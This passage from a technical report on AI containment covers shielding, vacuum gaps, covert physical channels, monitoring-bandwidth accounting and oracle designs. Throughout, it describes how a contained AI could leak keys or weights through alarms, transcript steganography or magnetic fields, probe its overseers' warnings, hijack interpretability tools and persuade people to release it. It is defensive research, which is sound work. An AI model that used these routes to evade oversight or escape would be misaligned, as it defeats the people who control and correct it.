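| Sound | Stops it, except through supports | Reflects high-pitched sound in air, but carries vibration | Lets it through | Weakens it, least at low pitch | Weaken vibration, except the slowest |
| Conducted heat | Stops it, except through supports | Lets it through | Lets it through | Delays it | Slow it a little |
| Radio | Lets it through | Stops it | Weakens it if the holes are small | Weakens it slightly | No effect |
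| Slow magnetic fields | Lets them through | Weakens them slightly | Lets them through | Lets them through | No effect |
| Light, including infrared | Lets it through | Stops it, but warms up and passes on the heat | Lets it through | Stops it, but warms up and passes on the heat | No effect |
| Moving matter | Lets it through, but a pressure sensor can reveal the hole | Stops it | Stops only large objects | Stops it | No effect |
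| Gravity | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through | No effect |

Gravity passes through every layer, but a computer moves almost no mass, so it barely changes the gravity outside. Draining a tonne of water from a tank 3 metres away changes local gravity by about 7 billionths of a metre per second squared, slightly less than a good portable gravity meter can resolve. Keeping the tank's level constant prevents this change. Gravitational waves, which Cohen and colleagues also considered, would be far weaker.

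### What an empty gap stops

Sound travels through air because molecules push their neighbours, so pumping out most of the molecules weakens it. A simple mechanical pump can reach 1 pascal (Pa), about a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, a vibrating wall pushes on the opposite wall roughly a hundred thousand times less strongly than it would through ordinary air, a reduction of about 100 dB.

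Stopping conducted heat takes a better vacuum. Thinner gas has fewer molecules to carry heat, but each one travels further before it hits another, and at first these two effects cancel out. In a 1 cm gap, conduction doesn't fall much until the pressure is below about 1 Pa, when most molecules fly straight from wall to wall. With one wall at 60 °C and the other at 20 °C, air at normal pressure conducts about 100 watts through each square metre. At 0.01 Pa, it conducts about half a watt.

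Light, radio waves and magnetic fields pass through a vacuum, so the gap does not stop them. For example, an indicator lamp on the computer is as visible through a vacuum as through air.

A metal wall already blocks nearly all ultrasound in air, so adding a vacuum gap helps little. The gap helps more against a low hum, because a wall resists slow vibrations less than fast ones. At 100 Hz, a 1 mm steel sheet weakens sound by only about 11 dB, and 10 cm of concrete weakens it by about 41 dB.

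### What bridges the gap

On Earth, something has to hold the inner box up. A steel foot carries vibration across the vacuum gap, and any support stiff enough to keep the box in place also transmits slow movements. Even magnetic levitation does this, because it exerts force without contact. Solid supports also conduct heat. Four stainless steel feet, each 10 cm² in cross-section and 10 cm tall, would conduct about 24 W between the 60 °C and 20 °C walls.

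Power cables cross the gap through a feedthrough, usually a metal pin sealed into ceramic. The ceramic keeps air out, but the pin conducts signals like any other wire, so the cable still needs the same filters. Two coils facing each other across the gap could transfer power without a wire, but the outer coil would have to supply more power whenever the computer drew more, and anyone measuring the outer coil's current would see the change.

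The vacuum also means that outside air presses on each square metre of wall with the weight of about ten tonnes, so a 2 m² door has to withstand about 20 tonnes. Bare concrete makes a poor vacuum wall because it is porous and releases water vapour for months. A builder would probably line it with welded steel, which would also shield against radio waves.

### Pressure sensors as tripwires

The vacuum is more useful as an alarm. Suppose a gap 10 cm wide surrounds the small case's room and holds about 6 m³. A hole of 1 mm² to the open air would raise the pressure by about 3 Pa every second, so an ordinary gauge would detect it almost at once. Anyone who drilled through the wall or pushed an object out would set off the alarm, unless they first built an airtight chamber around the hole and pumped it out.

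A pressure sensor detects only gas, so it does not detect light, radio, magnetic fields, vibration in the supports, or an optical fibre sealed into the wall before the pumps started.

Pressure can also rise without a breach, because plastics, paint and even clean metal slowly release gas. The alarm should therefore respond only to a sudden rise. In Cohen's design, a false alarm would kill the operator. An ordinary laboratory could instead have the sensor cut the power and erase the computer's memory.

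Warm walls release more gas than cool ones, so the gauge reading may rise and fall with the computer's workload. The gauge's continuous record should therefore stay inside the enclosure, and only a single alarm contact should lead out, as with the cooling.

MIRI suggests a much cheaper way to detect anyone who tunnels under a data centre and drills up into the servers. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter when a drill hit it, and a metal plate between the glass and the rack would block radio signals. This protects only the floor, but unlike a vacuum gap, it needs no pump.

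### Getting heat across a vacuum

Every warm surface gives off infrared light, and this is the only way heat can cross an empty gap. Two large black surfaces facing each other exchange

q = σ(T₁⁴ − T₂⁴)

where q is the heat flow in watts per square metre, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures in kelvin. A surface at 60 °C gives off 698 W/m² and one at 20 °C sends back 419 W/m², which leaves a flow of about 280 W/m².

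The small case gives off 500 W and would need 1.8 m² of such surface. The rack case would need 465 m², an area larger than a basketball court.

Concrete, glass and most paints are nearly black in the infrared, whatever colour they look. Polished metal gives off and absorbs only about 5 per cent as much infrared as a black surface. With polished metal on both sides of the gap, the heat flow drops about fortyfold, to 7 W/m². The small case would then need 71 m² of surface to shed its heat, and the rack 18,600 m².

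The designer must therefore choose between hiding heat and removing it. If the small case's room faced the vacuum with bare concrete over all 59 m² of its surface, the inner wall would settle only about 2 °C above the outer one, and anyone measuring the outer wall could follow slow changes in the computer's load. With polished metal, very little would show outside at first, but over many days the inner wall would climb to about 67 °C.

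The operator's air runs out long before that, so a small room with mirror-like walls can manage a session without any cooling.

The earlier figure of 43 kg of ice for an eight-hour session counted only the heat that melting absorbs. If the meltwater also warms to 25 °C, each kilogram absorbs about 439,000 joules and the session needs 33 kg. In Cohen's layout the inner vacuum separates the operator from the computer, so ice on the operator's floor would mainly have to absorb the operator's own 100 W. That would take about 7 kg for the session, while cooling the rack with ice would take 1.1 tonnes an hour.

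For continuous service, a builder could fit the rack's 465 m² into a stack of plates. Plates warmed by the rack's sealed coolant loop would alternate with plates cooled by the building's water, with vacuum between them. If the plates measured 2 by 2 metres and were spaced 5 cm apart, the stack would be about 6 metres long, the length of a small shipping container. No water or pipe would cross the vacuum.

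The stack's large metal plates would face each other and form a capacitor, which would pass fast voltage signals unless the builder earthed the plates. Slow temperature changes would still cross as infrared. The falling-water tank does nearly the same job with simpler parts, so a vacuum is hard to justify as part of the cooling in the rack case.

### Computers in orbit

A satellite has vacuum on every side and no supports or pipes, so it can lose heat only as infrared. Companies that want to put AI data centres in orbit are now testing how well this works.

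Starcloud, a start-up, launched an Nvidia H100 accelerator in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. Google followed on 1 October 2026 with a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips. The chips' heat passes through a putty-like material into layers of aluminium and copper, then to a radiator panel that faces space. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced at the end of October that one of the chips had answered its first prompt.

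The chips on Google's Suncatcher satellite can't run continuously, and reports differ on why. According to Scripps News, project lead Beals told the New York Times that they run for about 15 minutes and then shut down to cool. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) puts the run time at about 20 minutes and attributes the limit to the power supply, which produces up to 1 kW and can run only one chip at a time.

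Information Age's *Pings in space* supports the heat explanation. It reports that the chips can give off over 100,000 watts per square metre, while the radiators shed only about 300. A radiator about 330 times the chip's area would keep up, so a chip of 8 cm² would need less than a third of a square metre. The pauses may therefore be due more to this satellite's small size than to any limit on cooling in a vacuum.

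SpaceX plans a satellite, AI1, that is close to the rack case. Its computers would draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, according to SpaceX's *Starmind*. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* reports that Elon Musk compares this to one Nvidia GB300 rack, which needs about 140 kW on Earth. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite* gives the area of the satellite's liquid-filled radiators as up to 110 m².

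No machine of this size has flown yet. Notebookcheck expects the first AI1 prototypes in early 2027. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced a 72-accelerator computer for these satellites. It weighs about half a tonne and should also fly in 2027. Some of the products Nvidia described are still in development, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). The computer's materials release almost no gas in a vacuum, which would also help anyone putting electronics inside an enclosure's vacuum gap.

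The radiator figures differ widely:

| System | Heat | Radiator area | Heat per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 70 kW | 422 m² | 170 W |
| Trade estimate for orbital computing | 1,000 kW | 1,200 m² | 830 W |
| AI1, at average power | 120 kW | up to 110 m² | 1,090 W |
| Rack case, across a vacuum gap on the ground | 130 kW | 465 m² | 280 W |

Tom's Hardware took the space station figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the trade estimate from SatNews. The station's radiators shed less heat partly because they run colder.

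AI1's figure is about four times the figure for the gap on the ground, which is physically possible. The wall across a gap radiates 419 W/m² back, while deep space returns almost nothing. A panel in space can also radiate from both faces. At 60 °C, a black panel could shed nearly 1,400 W per square metre of panel, minus whatever it absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. SpaceX's number is still a design figure that nobody has tested in flight.

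SpaceX advertises that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space", while critics argue in Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* that space traps heat inside objects. Both descriptions are fair. A vacuum is an excellent insulator, so a machine surrounded by one stays cool only if it has enough radiator area.

A vacuum doesn't hide heat either. On 25 November 2026, US regulators approved up to one million SpaceX satellites. Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026) reports that astronomers had warned that heat from the satellites could interfere with infrared observations. If a telescope can detect that heat, someone may also be able to track changes in it.

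Orbit also leaves the intended channels open. An AI system there would have no power cable or coolant pipe to signal through, but it would run on a satellite built to communicate. SpaceX's satellites will send their results by laser, and Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) notes that they may use radio for control if the lasers fail.

### How solid metal stops radio

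A radio wave that hits metal drives electric currents in the surface, and those currents cancel the wave as it goes deeper. The skin depth is the distance over which the field falls to 37 per cent of its strength, a loss of about 9 dB:

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

where δ is the skin depth, ρ the metal's electrical resistivity, f the frequency and μ its magnetic permeability, which measures how readily it takes up a magnetic field. A wave of a hundred times the frequency gets only a tenth as far.

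MIRI calculates how much mild steel weakens a signal at 800 MHz, the frequency of the memory-chip signals that crossed 15 cm of concrete. The skin depth at that frequency is about 7 micrometres, so a 1 mm sheet is about 140 skin depths thick and should in theory weaken the signal by over 1,200 dB. No instrument could measure what remains, and in practice any signal that escapes a steel box has come through a seam or a hole.

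Thin metal does much less at low frequencies. These are the values for copper:

| Frequency | Skin depth | Absorbed by 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz (European mains) | 9.2 mm | 1 dB |
| 1 kHz | 2.1 mm | 4 dB |
| 100 kHz | 0.2 mm | 42 dB |
| 10 MHz | 0.02 mm | 420 dB |

Currents flowing around a large closed box oppose the field too and add to these figures, but their contribution also shrinks as the field changes more slowly.

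### What a rating of 100 dB is worth

MIRI reports that some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification, NSA 94-106, weaken radio signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by about 100 dB, so only about one ten-billionth of the power gets out.

Whether this is enough depends on what is transmitting. Suppose someone hides a 0.1 W radio inside, about as strong as a Wi-Fi router. The shield removes 100 dB and the first metre of air outside typically removes another 40 dB, leaving 10⁻¹⁵ W at a simple antenna. For a signal this weak, capacity is at most the received power divided by N₀ ln 2, where N₀ is the natural noise per hertz, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ W at room temperature. This limits the radio to about 360,000 bit/s.

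Unmodified hardware radiates far less power than the hidden radio. US interference rules allow a home computer to emit about a tenth of a microwatt at any one frequency, a millionth of the radio's power. Behind the same shield, that could carry 0.4 bit/s, though a rack of servers probably emits more. Because a 100 dB shield is weak against a planted transmitter, it is a strong defence only for a laboratory that has inspected its hardware.

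For that reason MIRI adds jammers, which transmit noise at the racks from inside the enclosure. Antennas behind the jammers detect hidden radios. The antenna can subtract the known noise, as on the power cable, or the jammer can switch off briefly while the antenna receives. The metal walls keep the jamming from affecting anyone outside.

A designer should not add the jammer's protection to the shield's, because the shield weakens the jammer's noise as much as it weakens the signal, and someone outside receives the two in the same ratio as someone inside. The jammer is most useful where the shield is faulty, because noise leaks through the same crack as the signal and helps to mask it.

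MIRI estimates that the 68 m² of 1 mm steel sheet around eight racks would weigh about 534 kg and cost only $310 to $445, so most of the shield's cost would come from cutting and joining the sheet. But cooling air, heavy cables and many optical fibres have to pass through it, which makes 100 dB of shielding hard to reach around AI racks. MIRI would accept a cheaper box that routes everything through bent conduits and covers air openings with honeycomb mesh.

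### Slow magnetic fields

A changing current produces a magnetic field, and a slow field passes through a metal wall that blocks radio completely. MIRI cites three demonstrations:

- A stock computer in a Faraday cage sent 40 bit/s to a receiver 1.5 metres away.
- Another sender reached 5 bit/s from inside a Faraday bag, at a distance of 12.5 cm.
- Purpose-built coils sent 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminium.

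In another measurement it cites, 1 cm of copper completely blocked fields at 100 kHz, but below 200 Hz it weakened higher-frequency fields no more than lower-frequency ones.

MIRI leaves this channel out of its defences because it is slow, which is consistent with a limit of a few kilobits per second. Even at 40 bit/s, however, a 256-bit key leaks in 6.4 seconds, and higher rates are possible. If a wall passes everything below 200 Hz and the receiver has a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the capacity formula gives about 2,000 bit/s. A rack that varies its load by 39 kW on an internal supply of about 50 volts changes its current by nearly 800 amps, far more than any desktop computer can.

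Distance is the cheapest defence. The field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance, so moving the nearest possible receiver from 1.5 to 6 metres makes the field 64 times weaker, a loss of 36 dB. A locked corridor around the enclosure can provide that distance.

Steel and some nickel alloys draw magnetic fields into themselves and lead them around the protected space. Several nested layers can weaken even fields that change very slowly, but the best alloys are expensive and lose much of their effect if a builder bends or drops them after heat treatment.

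A dummy load helps less here than on the power cable. It keeps the total current steady, but the current shifts between a heater and the chips, which are in different places, and a nearby magnetic sensor may be able to detect the shift.

### Why mesh is weaker than it looks

Builders like mesh because air and light pass through it. Chapman, Hewett and Trefethen (2015), in *Mathematics of the Faraday Cage*, could not find a standard calculation to support the common assumption that a cage of wires works almost as well as a metal sheet. They think the best-known treatment, in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, is wrong. It predicts that the field inside falls exponentially, but Feynman gave all the wires equal charge, whereas the wires in a real cage are connected and therefore have equal voltage.

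They modelled a ring of parallel wires with a charge outside it and calculated the field at the centre. For a ring 1 metre in radius and wires 2 mm thick, their results correspond to this much shielding:

| Wires | Spacing | Reduction at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 cm | 17 dB |
| 80 | 8 cm | 25 dB |
| 160 | 4 cm | 33 dB |
| 320 | 2 cm | 43 dB |

Each doubling of the number of wires weakens the field only two- to threefold, because it takes work to push charge onto a thin wire and the wires never hold enough to cancel the outside field. Thicker wires hold more charge and shield better. When they are thick enough to touch, the ring becomes a closed shell and the shielding in the model is perfect.

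The model is two-dimensional and covers only constant electric fields. *Is Feynman's Analysis of Electrostatic Screening Correct?* (2016) notes that a Faraday cage also involves changing fields, the direction in which waves vibrate, and skin depth. Hewett and Hewitt (2016), in *Homogenized boundary conditions and resonance effects in Faraday cages*, found that a wire cage can resonate at certain frequencies and strengthen the field inside it. *Electromagnetic shielding by thin periodic structures and the Faraday cage effect* (2018) extended the analysis to three dimensions. Parallel wires block only waves that vibrate in some directions, while a mesh whose wires join where they cross blocks waves that vibrate in any direction.

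A buyer should ask for measured shielding figures for any mesh and check that its wires are welded or soldered where they cross. For an enclosure that needs 100 dB, solid sheet is safer.

### Vents, doors and seals

A honeycomb of metal tubes shields an air opening much better than a flat mesh does. A radio wave fades quickly inside a metal tube much narrower than its wavelength, losing about 32 dB for every diameter of depth if the tube is round. Tubes 5 mm wide and 20 mm deep would weaken signals up to 10 GHz by roughly 120 dB, although thousands of tubes side by side leak more than a single tube does.

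A single wire run through one of the vent's tubes ruins the shielding, because the wire and the tube together carry all frequencies. Technicians sometimes run a thermometer cable through a vent because the hole is convenient.

A metal pipe 45 mm across, the size the rack needs, blocks radio below about 3.9 GHz when it is full of air, but only below about 0.4 GHz when it is full of water, because water makes the pipe electrically wider. Water also absorbs some of what gets through, but not enough to rely on in a short pipe. Splitting the flow among twenty 10 mm metal tubes at the wall raises the limit to about 2 GHz.

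Doors leak through the thin gaps around their edges. The length of a gap matters far more than its width. At 800 MHz, a slit 19 cm long, half a wavelength, lets radio out about as well as an antenna would, even if it is a fraction of a millimetre wide. A common rule of thumb for shorter slits is

shielding in dB = 20 log₁₀(λ / 2L)

where λ is the wavelength and L the length of the slit. A gap of 1 cm leaves only about 25 dB at 800 MHz. Manufacturers therefore line door frames with rows of springy metal fingers that press against the door every few millimetres. Fingers bend, wear and collect dirt, and a painter who covers the contact surface can undo the shield in an afternoon.

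A door that has to keep out both air and radio waves needs two kinds of seal, because rubber holds a vacuum but doesn't conduct electricity, while metal fingers conduct but let air through. Each seal adds to the force and precision needed to close the door.

### Testing the shield

An inspector can test a shield by placing a transmitter inside and checking for leaks from the outside, as MIRI proposes to do with the jammers. To measure the shielding, the inspector sets a transmitter and a receiver a fixed distance apart in the open, takes a reading, and repeats it with the wall between them. The difference in decibels is the shielding at that frequency. The IEEE 299 standard describes this kind of procedure for shielded rooms.

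The transmitter has to be strong enough to test the claimed attenuation. If the receiver would lose the signal after 80 dB of attenuation, detecting no signal outside doesn't prove that the wall provides 100 dB.

A metal room of 3 by 4 by 2.5 metres first resonates at about 62 MHz and then at many higher frequencies. A test at only a few frequencies can miss the worst resonances, so the inspector should sweep the whole range slowly. A rating from 100 MHz to 10 GHz does not cover magnetic fields at 50 Hz, which need a separate test with coils while the machine switches between idle and full load.

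The inspector should move the antenna along every seam, hinge and pipe, since an average over the whole wall can hide a bad corner. The inspector should test after the electricians and plumbers have finished, because makers often quote figures for a box with no cables or coolant. Repeating a short version of the test at the door each time someone has opened it would catch worn contact fingers early.

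In a hall with many identical enclosures, the inspector may have time to test only some. If a fraction p of them leak and the inspector tests n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in ten enclosures leaks, testing 20 gives about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. That may be enough for an inspector looking for evidence of cheating, but someone who owns a single enclosure has to test that enclosure.

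## How much watching leaks: the trade-off in numbers

A builder can add steel to a wall or a filter to a cable without making the computer inside less useful. But screens, logs and alarms exist to bring information out, so the only way to narrow the opening for observation is to learn less about the computer.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed simulated worlds in which researchers might study an AI before giving it access to the real one. He called the ideal of a world that leaks nothing "impossible, or at least pointless", because researchers have to observe the AI, and that alone lets some information out.

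Ordinary computer programs also have to reveal some information to do their job. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, points out that an election has to publish the tally although each vote is secret, and that a program that rejects a wrong password reveals that the guess was not the password. For programs like these, *Belief in Information Flow* describes rules that cap the leak, such as "at most k bits leak per execution". The reports that leave an enclosure need the same kind of cap.

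### Counting the possible reports

Suppose a report leaves the enclosure every T seconds and can take N different values. It then leaks at most

log₂(N) / T bits per second

A sender can use N possible reports to convey at most N different messages, whatever code it uses, because the reader learns only which report arrived. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves a version of this limit for systems in which the reader also makes choices, such as what to ask next. If the output involves no randomness, the maximum leak is the logarithm of the largest number of different outputs possible under any one reader strategy.

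N has to include every difference a reader could notice. If a report sometimes fails to arrive, its absence counts as one extra value. Arrival time counts too, as with the yes-or-no verdicts described earlier, so reports should leave on a fixed schedule. The designer also can't subtract the bits that tell the overseers something useful, because a test score and a fragment of a key look alike as numbers, and the enclosed system may be able to choose which to send.

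### Three levels of watching

The table assumes a language model that writes 1,000 tokens a minute. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and each takes 17 bits to specify if the vocabulary has about 131,000 of them. The overseers could receive an alarm signal once an hour, everything the model writes, or a copy of part of its internal state. That state consists of activations, the numbers the model computes to produce its next token. For the copy, the table assumes one vector (a list of numbers) of 16,384 activations per token, at 16 bits each.

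| What leaves | Calculation | Rate | Total in thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm bit an hour | 1 / 3,600 | 0.0003 bit/s | 720 bits |
| Full transcript | 1,000 × 17 / 60 | 280 bit/s | 730 million bits |
| One activation vector per token | 1,000 × 16,384 × 16 / 60 | 4.4 Mbit/s | 11 trillion bits |

An hourly alarm can report only conditions that somebody defined beforehand, so the system may misbehave in other ways without setting it off. Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires, which might detect that a program has modified itself, from semantic ones, which might detect a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017 they thought it too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody had yet invented most of the algorithms that such tripwires would have to analyze. Like a bare "fail", an alarm doesn't show what went wrong. At one bit an hour, it could still leak a 256-bit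 key in under eleven days.

The transcript shows what the system wrote, including bad advice, threats and mistakes that no tripwire covered, but not why it wrote them or whether it would behave the same way if it believed nobody was reading. The text arrives at roughly 750 words a minute, about three times as fast as most people read, so overseers would have to read samples or let software choose passages. The system could also hide data in the text, and a 256-bit key fits into 16 tokens. Ordinary English carries very roughly one bit per character, so if the text has to pass for ordinary English, the hidden rate is probably nearer 70 bit/s than 280, but the designer should plan for the higher figure.

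A model's activations may reveal things that its text doesn't, such as that it has recognised a test. Nobody can read 16,384 numbers by eye, so researchers rely on interpretability tools, which are software for finding meaning in a model's internal state. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field's success stories were multiplying fast, but that outsiders' responses still ranged from scepticism to dismissal. Overseers should therefore treat a clean result from such a tool as weak evidence of good behaviour.

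Watching a model's activations can leak about 15,000 times as many bits per second as watching its transcript. In 36 hours the activation feed carries as many bits as the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model. A model probably can't set every bit of its own activations at will, so the rate for a deliberate message should be lower, but there is no established figure for it. One vector is also only a sample of the activations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, computes a vector of this length in each of 126 layers, and copying all of them would take 550 Mbit/s.

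Most of this traffic doesn't need to leave the enclosure. A reading program inside could examine 16 billion bits of activations an hour and send out a single bit as an alarm, much as Petrie and colleagues propose having a trusted processor check an accelerator's work. The bound applies only to what crosses the boundary, so if the AI system took over the reading program, it could still send only one bit an hour, provided that separate hardware enforced the limit, but the overseers could no longer trust the alarm.

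### Why a rare alarm counts as a full bit

An alarm that sounds once in a thousand hours leaks, on average, far less than one bit an hour. Entropy, Shannon's measure of information, depends on how likely each outcome is. An alarm with a 0.1 per cent chance of sounding in any hour has an entropy of about 0.011 bits per hour.

But the 0.1 per cent figure applies only when nobody is using the alarm to signal. A system that can set it off at will can make it sound in half of all hours, in any pattern, and so send one full bit per hour. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) therefore equates worst-case leakage with the channel's capacity, which is the most information that any choice of inputs could send through it.

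The branch of computer security that does this accounting is quantitative information flow. It starts from a simple balance:

initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty

Researchers had mostly been measuring these quantities with Shannon's averages. Smith showed how badly an average can mislead, using two small programs that each handle a secret. For a 256-bit key, they come out like this:

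| What the program prints | Average leak | Chance of guessing the key afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The whole key if its last three bits are zeros, otherwise just "1" | 32.2 bits | At least 1 in 8 |
| Always the last 33 bits of the key | 33 bits | 1 in 2²²³ |

The program that gives away the whole key one time in eight looks slightly safer, judged by average leakage, than the one that leaves 223 bits unknown. Smith proposed measuring the chance that an attacker guesses the secret in one try, and counting each doubling of that chance as one leaked bit. By this measure, the first program leaks 253 bits and the second leaks 33.

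The formula for reports already uses this worst-case measure. A report with N possible values can multiply anyone's chance of guessing a secret by at most N. As Mestel explains, the same limit applies to any secret related to what the sender knows, even if the relationship is unknown, so the designer doesn't have to list every secret inside the enclosure.

A designer can claim a lower leak figure for a rare alarm by making frequent alarms impossible. If the hourly alarm resets itself, it has 2⁷²⁰ possible histories in thirty days and can carry 720 bits. If the first alarm ends the run, there are only 721 possible histories, one for each hour in which it might sound and one in which it never does, so it can carry 9.5 bits. Ending the run at the third alarm instead would allow about 26 bits.

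Mestel proves that, in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, the total leak grows either logarithmically or linearly with time. He calls the first case "safe" and the second "dangerous", and shows that an efficient algorithm can distinguish them. An alarm that ends the run is safe in this sense, although 9.5 bits would still be enough for a signal agreed in advance.

### Answers from a short list

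The other way to lower the rate is to reduce N. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to oracles, AI systems that act only by answering questions. Its low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that the designers believe could not lead to the oracle's release. The shortest useful list is yes and no. A choice from 32 answers carries 5 bits. For more general answers, the paper suggests estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, though nobody has a reliable way to make that estimate.

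In one of their examples, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which share will do best over the next week. People act on the answer, wait, and then reward the oracle according to how the share ranked:

reward = (number of companies − rank) / (number of companies − 1)

The best share earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle must optimize only its reward for the current question, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

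Splitting a question between several oracles can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. This is safe if people can check the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they ask for the second half. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The limit therefore has to apply to the total that people will read before they can check any of it.

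Short lists restrict the overseers too. *Contest*, an appeal for good questions to put to such oracles, concedes that users can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. They also have to avoid questions where giving the answer could decide the outcome. For example, if an oracle predicts that an obscure share will rise, investors may rush to buy it and make the prediction come true.

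Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is meant to have no motive to manipulate its readers, so its answers can be any length. Usually the operators switch it off without a reward before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system scores it against what happens. Only unread answers earn a reward, so the oracle can't increase its reward by influencing a reader.

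They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions, but not when they were public, because publishing them changed the profits. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make training more likely to produce one. A designer can count the answers on a list much more easily than establish what an oracle is trying to achieve.

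Babcock and colleagues include restricting the AI to yes-or-no answers among their strictest measures, and would also securely shuffle the answers before they leave the enclosure. If nobody outside can undo the shuffle, ten answers reveal only how many were yes. That count has 11 possible values, so it can carry about 3.5 bits instead of 10, but the overseers no longer know which question got which answer.

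*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle gives its users little assurance of safety if its aims conflict with theirs. Limiting the oracle to 5 bits makes persuasion harder, but a 5-bit answer can still be false, and acting on a bad 5-bit recommendation may do as much damage as acting on a long one.

### Whether to add another inspection tool

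Researchers disagree about whether overseers should look as deeply as they can. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, an essay from a 2022 research programme, makes the case for restraint. Anything that lets researchers study an AI also lets the AI influence them, so another tool, or another person reading the output, adds a way to fail. In simplified form, the essay would open a channel only if

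scientific value > added chance of escape × cost of an escape

If an escape would be a million times as bad as the test is valuable, the test is worth running only if it adds less than one in a million to the chance of escape. For a sufficiently capable model, the essay recommends removing a tool or researcher unless the knowledge they could provide justifies the risk.

The essay proposes running tests in order of value per bit leaked. Automated tests that return a percentage come first, since a whole percentage from 0 to 100 leaks only 6.7 bits. More detailed experiments follow, then coarse interpretability tools, then finer ones for detecting deception. If the model fails at any stage, the researchers retrain it or shelve it before opening a wider channel.

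The essay has little evidence about people. Its main example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, shared confidential information about it and lost his job. His case shows that a chatbot can mislead a tester without trying to, but one case isn't enough to estimate the risk per bit. By the essay's own account, neither side of its inequality is easy to estimate, and the same number of bits is less risky when people have time to think about them.

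*Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* argues that an AI might arrange its internal state so that the program reading it malfunctions and comes under the AI's control. Researchers have done something comparable with DNA, synthesising a strand that attacked the computer analysing its sequence. A commenter replied that engineers can secure a narrow, well-defined interface much more easily than a whole AI system, and that a tool that cuts the power when it detects a certain plan doesn't need a person to read its output. The author accepted that this was fairly secure, but thought a superintelligent AI would make sure the tool never detected the plan.

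The case for looking deeper is that researchers can't correct a fault they haven't seen. A commenter on the 2022 essay argued that safe testing achieves nothing if the problem doesn't show in the system's behaviour, so the important thing is "to expand the range of problems we can detect". On this view, a narrow channel can itself be dangerous, because a laboratory may release a system it doesn't understand based on a run of passed tests.

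Marius, in *The defender's advantage of interpretability*, also favours more inspection, but on different grounds. He argues that interpretability research generally does more to make AI safe than to make it powerful. A critic replied that a tool can still hurt the defenders if it yields little knowledge per bit, if the AI is very capable, or if the enclosure is weak. Another reader observed that the two were addressing different risks. Marius was concerned that published research might speed up AI development, while his critic feared that an AI might use the tool to escape.

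Keeping the tool inside the enclosure and capping its output removes much of this conflict. The tool can be as intrusive as the researchers like, since only its short verdict adds to the leak. Researchers who want to explore the raw activations could leave the recordings inside and send in queries, counting every answer against the limit. A hundred answers, each given as a percentage, would use 670 bits, about as many as thirty days of the hourly alarm. That is a small leak for a laboratory protecting a large model's weights, but far too large for one protecting a key. We would accept the wider channel for a modest model that could do little harm outside, because what researchers learn about the model may help them test its successors.

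### What the observers give away

When people watch an AI, information usually flows back to it as well. According to a blog report of a talk by Chalmers, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he wanted people to be able to see what happens inside the enclosure without the AI being able to discern their reactions. Otherwise it could learn how to persuade them to let it out.

A 50-word question carries up to about 1,100 bits into the enclosure, at 17 bits a token, and its wording may also show what the researchers are worried about. An "approved" or "rejected" carries only one bit, but a series of them can reveal more. Suppose the operators send a warning whenever a message looks suspicious. A system that could make its messages more or less suspicious in 1,024 steps would need ten attempts to find the level at which the operators react, because each warning or silence halves the remaining range.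 The operators can prevent this by sending the same acknowledgement every time, on a fixed schedule, and ending the run without warning when something is wrong.

Babcock and colleagues suggest stopping an AI from accumulating information about its researchers across runs, which they expect to add only a modest burden. Restoring the system from a copy made before the run does this. Retraining it on its overseers' corrections undoes this protection, because the model carries traces of those corrections into every later run.

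They would also withhold personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the hardware and software the AI runs on. Researchers control everything a contained system learns from, so such secrets are easier to keep than in ordinary computer security. However, one of the main hopes for making AI safe is to teach it what people value, which would also help it manipulate them.

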